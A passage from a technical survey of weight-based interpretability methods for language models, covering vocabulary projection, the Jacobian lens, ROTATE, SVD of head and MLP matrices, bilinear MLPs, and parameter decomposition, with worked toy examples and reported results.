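| Monday | 3 | −1 | −2.86 | +8.6 |
| Friday | 1 | −1 | −0.73 | +2.2 |

The neuron responds mainly to *Monday*, with a negative activation, so it promotes *Friday*, as in a list of opening days, and suppresses the drinks at the top of its word list. The convention of flipping neurons so that $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{gate}}$ is positive would have prevented this misreading, since it turns the output vector into $(-1, -0.5, -1)$ and puts *Friday* first, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for real neurons.

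The input lists are usually less reliable than the output lists. The product of $w_{\text{gate}}$ with a token's embedding is the gate sum the neuron would have if the stream held only that embedding. This is a fair approximation near the beginning of the model. By layer 20, the stream also holds everything the earlier layers have added, and the embedding may be a small part of it. But Dar and colleagues found that the input and output vectors of the same neuron tend to give similar tokens, which would be unlikely if the input lists were noise.

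On the input side, rewriting a dot product with the residual stream exactly in terms of tokens requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues used the transpose instead, because nobody can read all 50,000 scores, and the top few from the exact inverse represent the vector poorly.

One can also compare a neuron's vectors with each other, without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons this way and found that many are what they call input manipulators. The output vector of such a neuron lies along a direction the neuron also reads, so it strengthens or weakens something already in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between $w_{\text{out}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ shows this even where the token lists are gibberish, but it doesn't show what the direction means.

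### Token tables for attention heads

A head needs two projections, one for its QK matrix and one for its OV matrix. Both matrices act on the stream at both ends, so each gives a table with a row and a column for every token:

$$T_{QK} = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_E, \qquad T_{OV} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E.$$

An entry of $T_{QK}$ is the attention score between a current token (row) and an earlier token (column), before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. An entry of $T_{OV}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of the row's token when the head attends only to the column's token. Elhage and colleagues read heads this way in their toy transformers.

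Suppose that a head in the toy model has a single internal dimension. Its query is the first coordinate of the current token, and its key is minus the first coordinate of the earlier token. The first coordinate is 2 for drinks and $-2$ for weekdays, so the QK score is 4 between a drink and a weekday and $-4$ between two drinks or two weekdays. The OV matrix copies the third coordinate and discards the rest, which gives this table:

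| | Attends to *tea* | Attends to *coffee* | Attends to *Monday* | Attends to *Friday* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of *tea* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of *coffee* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of *Monday* | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Logit of *Friday* | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the text "Friday tea coffee", the current token is the last one, *coffee*. The scores are 4 for *Friday* and $-4$ for each drink, so over 99.9% of the attention goes to *Friday*. The head then raises the logit of *Friday* by about 1 and lowers that of *Monday* by the same amount. A head copies the tokens it attends to when the diagonal entries of its OV table are positive, as they are here for the weekdays.

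In a one-layer model without MLPs, the two tables and the direct table $W_U W_E$ describe nearly everything the model does, apart from word order and normalisation. They also show errors the model can't avoid. The OV table depends only on the attended token, and the QK table doesn't describe the output. A head that completes both "take … into account" and "take … for granted" by attending to *take* must therefore raise the logits of both *account* and *granted* in each case, which also makes "take … into granted" more likely. Elhage and colleagues pointed out such errors in their one-layer models.

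In larger models, the full tables have billions of entries. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives 2.5 billion per table, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 gives over 16 billion, so it is easier to keep the thin matrices separate and calculate one row or column at a time, such as the OV column for *Paris*. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row of the QK table changes nothing after the softmax, so it helps to subtract each row's mean before looking for the table's largest entries. With rotary position embeddings, the QK table is different for every distance between the two tokens.

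Depth is a more serious problem because a head in layer 15, for example, reads a residual stream that many earlier layers have changed. Its attention may depend on information those layers added, such as that the previous token was a first name. No token embedding contains that information, so the head's QK table can look meaningless even though the head does something simple.

Dar and colleagues also read smaller pieces of a head, which they called subheads. Each internal dimension of a head pairs one row of $W_V$ with one column of $W_O$, and the pair forms a rank-one matrix. They projected both ends of this matrix to tokens and found that the two ends often give related tokens. But the internal basis of $W_V$ and $W_O$ is arbitrary, so the same head could compute the same function with quite different subheads. The full OV table doesn't have this problem, and neither do the pieces that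 singular value decomposition produces, which the next section covers.

The paper's best evidence that vocabulary projection captures something real comes from comparing models. Two copies of BERT, an older language model, had trained from different random starting weights, so their internal coordinates did not correspond. After projection to the shared vocabulary, each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other. A harder test moved weights from a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews into a model that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy without further training. Guessing gives 50%, so some meaning survives the translation, but much of it is lost.

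### Why the projection fails in early layers

The scores in $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ describe a neuron's direct effect on the output at any depth, because what the neuron writes stays in the stream until the end. But an early neuron mostly affects the output indirectly, through the later layers that read what it wrote, and the scores leave out these indirect effects.

In the toy model, let an early neuron have the output vector $(0, 1, 0)$. Its direct scores are 1 for *tea*, $-1$ for *coffee* and 0 for both weekdays, so it seems to help the model choose between drinks. Suppose that a later neuron reads the second coordinate and adds $(-2, 0, 0)$ to the stream for each unit of it. The early neuron's total effect on the final stream is then $(-2, 1, 0)$, and the scores become $-3$ for *tea*, $-5$ for *coffee* and 4 for each weekday. The early neuron therefore mainly favors weekdays over drinks,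 which its output vector alone doesn't show.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tries to include these indirect effects. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another vector changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average Jacobian from the stream at that layer to the final stream:

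$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones. The later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. After the name "Marie Curie", *physics* is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear in the next few sentences. Versions of the lens that count only the current position do just slightly better than the plain projection.

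The paper defined the lens for activations. To read a neuron's weights with it, one inserts $J_\ell$ between the two factors of the earlier formula:

$$z = W_U\, J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the plain projection. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, each $J_\ell$ has about 17 million numbers. Calculating these matrices takes the most compute, but it only has to happen once per model, and ready-made lenses exist for several open models.

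This gives up one of the main advantages of reading weights, because the result now depends on a sample of text. If a neuron matters only after a secret trigger phrase, and the phrase appears in none of the 1,000 prompts, the average will leave out how the later layers use that neuron after the trigger. Averaging can also produce an effect that never occurs. If the later neuron in the toy example is active in half of all contexts, the early neuron's effect on the final stream is $(-2, 1, 0)$ in those contexts and $(0, 1, 0)$ in the others. The average is $(-1, 1, 0)$, which gives each weekday a score of 2, although its true score in any context is 4 or 0.

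### How well the J-lens works

Even with the J-lens, the lists for roughly the first third of a model are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the token the model is about to produce. In the layers in between, it shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the plain projection on GPT-2 small and medium failed. The test applied each lens to the stream at a given layer, on 60 new prompts, and checked how highly it ranked the model's own top choice for the next token. In GPT-2 small, the plain projection did better at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two lenses were nearly tied at ranks of about 220.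 The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, so a second test looked up to five tokens further ahead, and the J-lens did worse there too.

Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_\ell$ seemed to help, putting the J-lens ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but its top tokens across all 60 prompts were just nine different filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two coordinates of the stream where GPT-2 has unusually large activations. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly regardless of the input.

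It is unclear how far this result extends. The replication fitted the lens on 30 prompts, and later 150, instead of 1,000. The plain projection also works unusually well on GPT-2, which left the J-lens little room to improve on it. Both tests concerned activations rather than weights. Still, the failure is a good reason to compare both projections on a new model before trusting either.

The choice of positions to average over may be part of the problem. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each prompt improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still didn't come out ahead in the comparison. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the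 results with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. J++ still produces one matrix per layer, so one can apply it to output vectors in the same way.

### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap revisited the case against reading single neurons by applying the J-lens to neurons' output vectors. Much of that case is based on what makes neurons fire. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of text looks polysemantic, but it may make the same contribution to the output each time. Shone and Dunlap therefore read what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

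Their example is the *John* neuron from the previous section, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model names a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common except the answer, and in both the neuron adds *John*. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention *John*. A plain reading of its output vector would also be wrong, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative, as with the *Friday* neuron in the toy model.

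The finding that about 1% of neurons or fewer contribute two unrelated concepts at once applies to a single moment, so a neuron could still promote one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative. The finding also depends on the J-lens, which can't detect a second concept that doesn't show up as tokens.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the plain projection failing in early layers, because a direction can have a stable effect even if the unembedding matrix associates a different direction with that effect. In the toy example, writing to the second coordinate in any layer before the later neuron promotes weekdays, even though $W_U$ links that coordinate to the choice between *tea* and *coffee*.

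Finally, they found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Reading one of them can therefore show part of how the model recalls the fact without explaining the whole answer.

### Splitting a neuron's token list

Some lists mix several themes. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE that separates them without running the model on any text. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

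$$\operatorname{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{average of } (z_i - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token scores. Take ten tokens. If five score 3 and five score $-3$, the kurtosis is 1. If one scores 9 and the other nine score $-1$, the mean and standard deviation are the same as before, but the kurtosis is 8.1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Mixing themes lowers the kurtosis. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a vector that gives ten cooking words the same high score and every other token zero has a kurtosis of about 10,000. Adding ten legal words with the same score halves the kurtosis. One can therefore look for a single theme by making small changes to the vector that raise its kurtosis.

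ROTATE does this by rotating the neuron's weight vector $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length, and minimising

$$-\lambda \log\!\left(1 + \operatorname{Kurt}(W_U v)\right) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The first term rewards a peaked token list, the second keeps $v$ close to the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Without the second term, the search could settle on a peaked direction unrelated to the neuron. After finding a direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens that stand out most and searches again, 50 times for each vector. It also hides "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and have extreme vectors that would otherwise pull the search toward them.

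To check that kurtosis tracks meaning, Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons were known for having token lists with a single theme. But removing them also damages the model's knowledge of the concept, so the shared theme is not just an accident.

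The main test was whether a channel predicts what activates the neuron. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. Avrahamy and colleagues ran this test on the gate vectors of 100 random neurons in each of four layers, and compared the channels with the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the same vectors.

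| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Best autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in all four layers, but in Gemma more than half of its channels still failed. The channels came from weights alone, but their descriptions drew on both their top tokens and real text that matched them, so the scores also depended on that text. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating text.

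Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so it made sense to project an early layer. For Llama, which has two separate matrices, Avrahamy and colleagues used only middle-to-late layers, where the residual stream best matches the unembedding matrix. They projected even the gate vectors through that matrix.

### Common misreadings

**A random vector can produce a tidy list.** Related words have similar rows in $W_U$, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. In the toy model, about 70% of random output vectors put both drinks at one end of the list and both weekdays at the other. If the four scores were unrelated, this would happen a third of the time. With a real vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the top score for a random vector is typically more than four standard deviations above the mean, so a top score that high can easily arise by chance.

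People and language models are good at finding a theme in a list of words. Avrahamy and colleagues tried a simple alternative to ROTATE: they took the top tokens of the plain projection, hid them, and took the next ones. On Gemma-2, this did no better than chance at predicting what activated the neuron. A sensible precaution is to mix the real lists with lists from random vectors of the same length and have someone label them all without knowing which is which. If the random lists get equally confident labels, the labels are weak evidence of what the component does.

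**Many concepts have no token of their own.** The J-lens and the plain projection both score single tokens, so both have this limit. If a model splits numbers into digits, no token stands for twenty-two, and a neuron for that number may produce a mixture of *2* and words about counting. A neuron that marks the second item in a list, or the end of a quotation, may produce nothing recognisable. An unreadable token list is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has no clear function.

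Some neurons add almost nothing directly to any token's logit but still change the prediction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which have unusually long output vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their token scores are therefore close to zero, but they make the stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. If a stream of length 10 gains a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, its length becomes 14.1, and a lead of 4 logits between two tokens falls to 2.8. The odds between them drop from about 55 to 1 to about 17 to 1. A neuron with a long output vector and token scores all close to zero is worth checking for this effect.

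**A neuron's output vector means little unless we know when the neuron fires.** The *John* and *Friday* neurons show how misleading the sign alone can be. Context matters too, because a neuron that promotes *not* would have the same token list whether it was completing a common phrase or reversing the answer to a question. Tigges and colleagues therefore describe each neuron by the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. The main role of one of their neurons involves Colorado, but it also has a rare role involving tornadoes that is easy to miss in a handful of examples. The minimum check is to record the neuron's activation on some ordinary text, note its usual sign, and read the matching end of the token list.

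## Splitting a weight matrix with linear algebra

Vocabulary projection applies to vectors, and an attention head's OV matrix has no obvious vector to project. The rows of $W_V$ and the columns of $W_O$ depend on the head's arbitrary internal basis, so researchers need directions that depend only on the product of the two matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions by writing the product as a sum of terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction, scales it, and outputs the result along another direction.

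### How SVD works

For any matrix $W$,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix. The dot product $v_i \cdot x$ measures how much of the input lies along the read direction $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ scales that amount, and the result multiplies the write direction $u_i$. The read directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions. Singular values are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first.

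The matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 3)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$ as it is. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and its directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to give it length 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

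For the input $(3, 1)$, the first piece contributes $(6, 6)$ and the second $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(7, 5)$, the same result as ordinary matrix multiplication. This matrix writes to the same directions it reads from, but most matrices don't. For example, the matrix with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$ reads the second coordinate and writes twice its value to the first.

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which here is $9 + 1 = 10$. The first piece therefore accounts for 90% of the matrix by this measure, and no other rank-one matrix comes closer to the original, so people usually start with the pieces that have the largest singular values.

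The sign of each pair is arbitrary. Replacing $(1, 1)$ with $(-1, -1)$ on both the reading and the writing side leaves the matrix unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Software picks one version for numerical reasons, so one needs activations to know which end of a token list the model uses, as with a gated neuron.

Equal singular values cause a worse problem. The matrix with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ doubles every input, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition. Nearly equal values make the directions sensitive to small changes in the matrix. The matrix with rows $(2.01, 0)$ and $(0, 1.99)$ has singular values of 2.01 and 1.99, and its directions lie along the axes. The matrix with rows $(2, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 2)$ has the same singular values, but its directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Changing each entry by 0.01 turns the directions by 45 degrees. Adding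 a little noise to the matrix and repeating the SVD can reveal this problem. If the noise mixes two directions, only the plane they span is meaningful.

### Decomposing a head or an MLP matrix

For a head's OV matrix, the procedure is:

1. Fold in the normalisation gains and form $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.
2. Calculate its SVD. In GPT-2 a head has 64 internal dimensions, so there are at most 64 nonzero singular values.
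3. Name each write direction from the token scores $W_U u_i$ and each read direction from $W_E^{\top} v_i$, looking at both ends of each list.

The toy head from the previous section, which copies the third coordinate, has one piece. It reads and writes $(0, 0, 1)$ with a singular value of 1. Both token lists have *Monday* at one end and *Friday* at the other, so the head copies whichever weekday it attends to.

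The QK matrix works the same way, except that $u_i$ reads the current token and $v_i$ reads the earlier one. Each pair adds $\sigma_i (u_i \cdot \hat{x}_i)(v_i \cdot \hat{x}_j)$ to the attention score, where $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the streams at the two positions. With rotary position embeddings, the decomposition is different for each distance between the positions.

In an MLP, a nonlinear function separates the input and output matrices, so each needs its own decomposition. The output matrix's write directions are in the residual stream and can be projected onto tokens. Its read directions are patterns across thousands of neurons, and the only way to describe them is to list the neurons with the largest entries. For the input matrix, the read directions are in the residual stream and the write directions are patterns across neurons.

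The result also depends on the scale of each SwiGLU neuron's output vector, which is arbitrary. Suppose two neurons have output vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the top write direction is $(1, 0)$. Rescaling the first output vector to $(0.2, 0)$, and adjusting $w_{\text{in}}$ to compensate, changes the top direction to $(0, 1)$. Rescaling each neuron before the SVD so that its $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ have equal length removes this ambiguity.

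### The first results on language models

Millidge and Black (2022) introduced this way of naming singular directions in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, working mainly with GPT-2 medium. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. The top direction of a matrix usually just separated common tokens from rare ones.

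They labelled 960 directions of the MLP input matrices by hand, which took about six hours, and then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 found a theme in about 40–50% of directions in some layers and 80–90% in others, with later layers generally doing better. The hand-labelled directions became less interpretable further down the list, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

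Millidge and Black then subtracted the "fire" piece from the head's weights. On a prompt that called for the word *fire*, this lowered the word's probability much more than removing other pieces did, while removing the "ice" piece raised it. But such edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers did similar work.

In the discussion below the post, readers objected that close singular values could make the directions unstable. The authors replied that their plot had been misleading and that the 64 meaningful values were reasonably well spaced. Readers also objected that SVD can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it would miss most concepts if the model stores thousands in 768 dimensions. The authors agreed, but suggested that a singular direction might be a useful average of similar concepts.

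A third reader pointed to latent semantic analysis, an old search technique that applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. This also produces themed word lists, even though the table only stores counts and does no processing. The themes in GPT-2's weights could therefore partly reflect which words often occur together. Brown, whose team had decomposed image classifiers in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), found that the top direction was less interpretable there too. In one network it tended to represent fur or hair, which many classes share.

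In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) turned the idea into a method for MLPs. They treat each rank-one piece as a "detector" that recognises an input pattern and an "effector" that the detector controls, and they measure how much each piece contributes directly to a prediction. In the GPT-2 family, this identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second model. The speed is expected, since SVD requires no training, and it is little evidence that the pieces match the model's own concepts.

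### Naming directions with sets of concepts

Token lists work poorly for concepts that have no token of their own. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so one can instead compare a singular vector with the embedding of any phrase. Gentile and colleagues used this comparison in SITH, a method they applied to the OV matrices in the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 write directions.

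Picking the nearest phrase can miss part of a direction's meaning. Suppose "red" is $(1, 0)$, "apple" is $(0, 1)$, and a singular vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The nearest phrase is "red", which leaves $(0, 0.6)$ unexplained. SITH subtracts the part it has explained and looks for another phrase that fits the remainder $r$, which here gives "apple". At each step it chooses the concept $c$ with the highest value of

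$$r \cdot c + \lambda \times \text{(average similarity of } c \text{ to the concepts already chosen)}.$$

The second term favours lists that make sense together. With five concepts per direction, one list was "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". All five involve the number two, which would be hard to recognise from the nearest phrase alone.

Gentile and colleagues measured how closely the concepts reconstructed each vector and had GPT-5-mini rate how well the concepts fitted together. Choosing the nearest phrases gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. Dropping the second term improved the reconstructions but made the lists less coherent. SITH scored between the two. The method selects for coherence, so its coherence ratings partly reflect its design. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions hardly reduced the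 model's accuracy on four image datasets, which is better evidence for the method.

They also edited the model by changing singular values. For Waterbirds, a test in which birds appear on misleading backgrounds, they set the values of background-related directions to zero.

| Test | Original model | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group of images | 47.9% | 70.6% |
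| Flowers | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| Finding the safe match for an unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Finding the safe match for an unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered the Waterbirds scores slightly, so the directions chosen using the labels mattered. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 81.8% and 68.0%, which suggests that most of the gain didn't require splitting heads. Removing unsafe concepts hardly worked. A version of CLIP trained for that purpose scored 46.3% and 62.3% on the last two tests.

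### Bilinear MLPs

SVD describes the matrices on either side of an MLP's nonlinear function but not the function itself. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a type of MLP that avoids this problem. A bilinear neuron is a SwiGLU neuron without the Swish, so its activation is just $(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$. If $d$ is an output direction of interest, such as a token's row of $W_U$, the whole layer's contribution along $d$ is

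$$x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_{\text{neurons}} (d \cdot w_{\text{out}})\,\tfrac{1}{2}\!\left(w_{\text{gate}} w_{\text{in}}^{\top} + w_{\text{in}} w_{\text{gate}}^{\top}\right).$$

The matrix $Q$ is symmetric, so it has an eigendecomposition. This resembles an SVD with the same directions on both sides, but its strengths, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, can be negative. The contribution then becomes

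$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

There are no cross terms between different eigenvectors $v_i$, so one can read each one separately.

Take a single neuron that multiplies $x_1$, which is 1 after a negation such as "not", by $x_2$, which is 1 when the context calls for a negative word such as "bad". Its eigenvalues are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ up to length, so

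$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The two terms cancel if only one input is present and give 1 if both are. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature promoted positive words after a negation, and its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$. The estimate from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They chose this example because it was clear, but in three language models, estimates from just two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the real activations of most features when those features were active.

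The results were cleaner for image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a few per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The eigenvectors also showed that models trained without added noise overfit to stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to design patterns that made it misclassify digits.

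None of this carries over directly to ordinary MLPs. With a gate sum of 3 and an input sum of 2, a bilinear neuron's activation is 6 and a SwiGLU neuron's is 5.7. If the gate sum is $-3$ instead, the bilinear neuron's activation is $-6$ but the SwiGLU neuron's is only $-0.28$, because its gate is nearly closed. Different inputs close different gates, so no fixed $Q$ describes the layer. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) showed how to rewrite an ordinary model's calculation as a linear map and apply SVD to it, but only for one input at a time.

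Bilinear models perform almost as well as SwiGLU models, so developers could choose to train them. However, in deep models the method still needs meaningful output directions to start from. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a sample of text.

### When concepts are not at right angles

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the model's concepts are not perpendicular. Suppose a matrix writes concept A as $(1, 0)$ and concept B as $(0.6, 0.8)$, each in response to its own input and with the same strength. The singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, and the write directions are $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$. The first direction is halfway between A and B, and the second is the direction of $A - B$.

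A recognisable sign of this failure is a strong direction whose token list mixes two themes, followed by a weaker one that contrasts them. The second list can look like a pair of opposites, even though A and B point in broadly similar directions. The "fire" and "ice" direction may be a real opposition, but its token list alone can't rule out this failure. The different singular values are also misleading, since the matrix writes both concepts equally strongly.

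Superposition makes this worse. If a matrix writes the five evenly spaced arrows from the earlier example with equal strength, both of its singular values are 1.58, and SVD returns two arbitrary perpendicular directions instead of the five concepts. Nearly equal singular values, with directions that change under slight noise, are therefore a warning sign that those directions may not match individual concepts.

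Training sometimes produces perpendicular concepts. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model to store 100 concepts in 50 dimensions while an attention head learned to match 20 pairs of them. The 40 concepts in those pairs became nearly perpendicular to the others, and the singular vectors of the QK matrix aligned with them. The pairs all had different strengths, which avoided the problem of equal singular values.

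They also proved that when a head needs only one pair and the concepts overlap, the head reads the direction that best separates its concept from the others. With A and B as above, a head that detects A reads $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A and is perpendicular to B. This singular vector detects A well but only roughly matches A's direction. Their evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect. A few singular directions often account for most of an attention score, as alignment predicts.

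### When a large singular value is not important

A singular value measures how much a matrix scales inputs along a direction, but not how often that direction occurs in the inputs. In the first example, the input $(5, -4)$ is mostly along the weaker direction, so the piece with singular value 3 contributes a vector of length 2.1, while the piece with singular value 1 contributes one of length 6.4.

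Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested this on GPT-2 small by learning which singular directions the model needed for three tasks. One task was to complete sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". When they kept about 9% of the directions and took the values for the rest mostly from an altered prompt, accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. The selected directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than the same number of the largest ones. In one important head, the largest direction only marked the first token of the text, while the 7th largest separated names from actions and the 28th responded to names.

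Small singular values can matter too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with random matrices, whose singular values fall within a known range. Directions with singular values outside this range matched common patterns in the model's activations. In several MLP matrices, this was true of values both below and above the range. Removing the smallest values after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance.

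*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) measures more directly how much Gemma-2-2B uses each direction. It calculates the share of an MLP's output, in squared length, that lies along the direction on ordinary text. In layer 12, the top singular directions averaged 1.5 percentage points more than random directions. When the matrix was cut into blocks of neurons and each block was decomposed separately, the resulting directions averaged 12.2 points more than random ones. This gap makes ordinary SVD look worse than it is. The paper's default settings produce 36 directions, and 36 perpendicular directions can't average more than 2.8%, because their shares add up to at most 100%. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same output can be counted several times and their average can exceed that limit.

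A simple remedy is to run the model on some text and rank the pieces by the average of $\sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot x)^2$ instead of by $\sigma_i$. If the order changes a lot, the singular values were a poor guide to how much the model uses each piece. The new ranking depends on the text, and it doesn't help with concepts that overlap. If the pieces don't have to be at right angles, a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. To choose among them, the interpretability company Goodfire trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few for any one input.

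## Learning a decomposition of the weights

Parameter decomposition trains a set of parts to meet three conditions. The parts must add up to the original weights, the model must need only a few of them on any one input, and each part must be simple, which mostly means low rank. SVD meets the first and third conditions, but it uses only the weight matrix, so it can't account for which parts an input needs.

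The earlier matrix stores five concepts as arrows in two dimensions. SVD splits it into two pieces, and almost every input uses both. Splitting it by columns instead gives five rank-one parts, one for each arrow. Each part has an effect only when its concept is present, so an input with one active concept uses only one part.

### From APD to VPD

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the network's memory. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the $k$ parts with the highest estimates, and trained their sum to reproduce the model's output.

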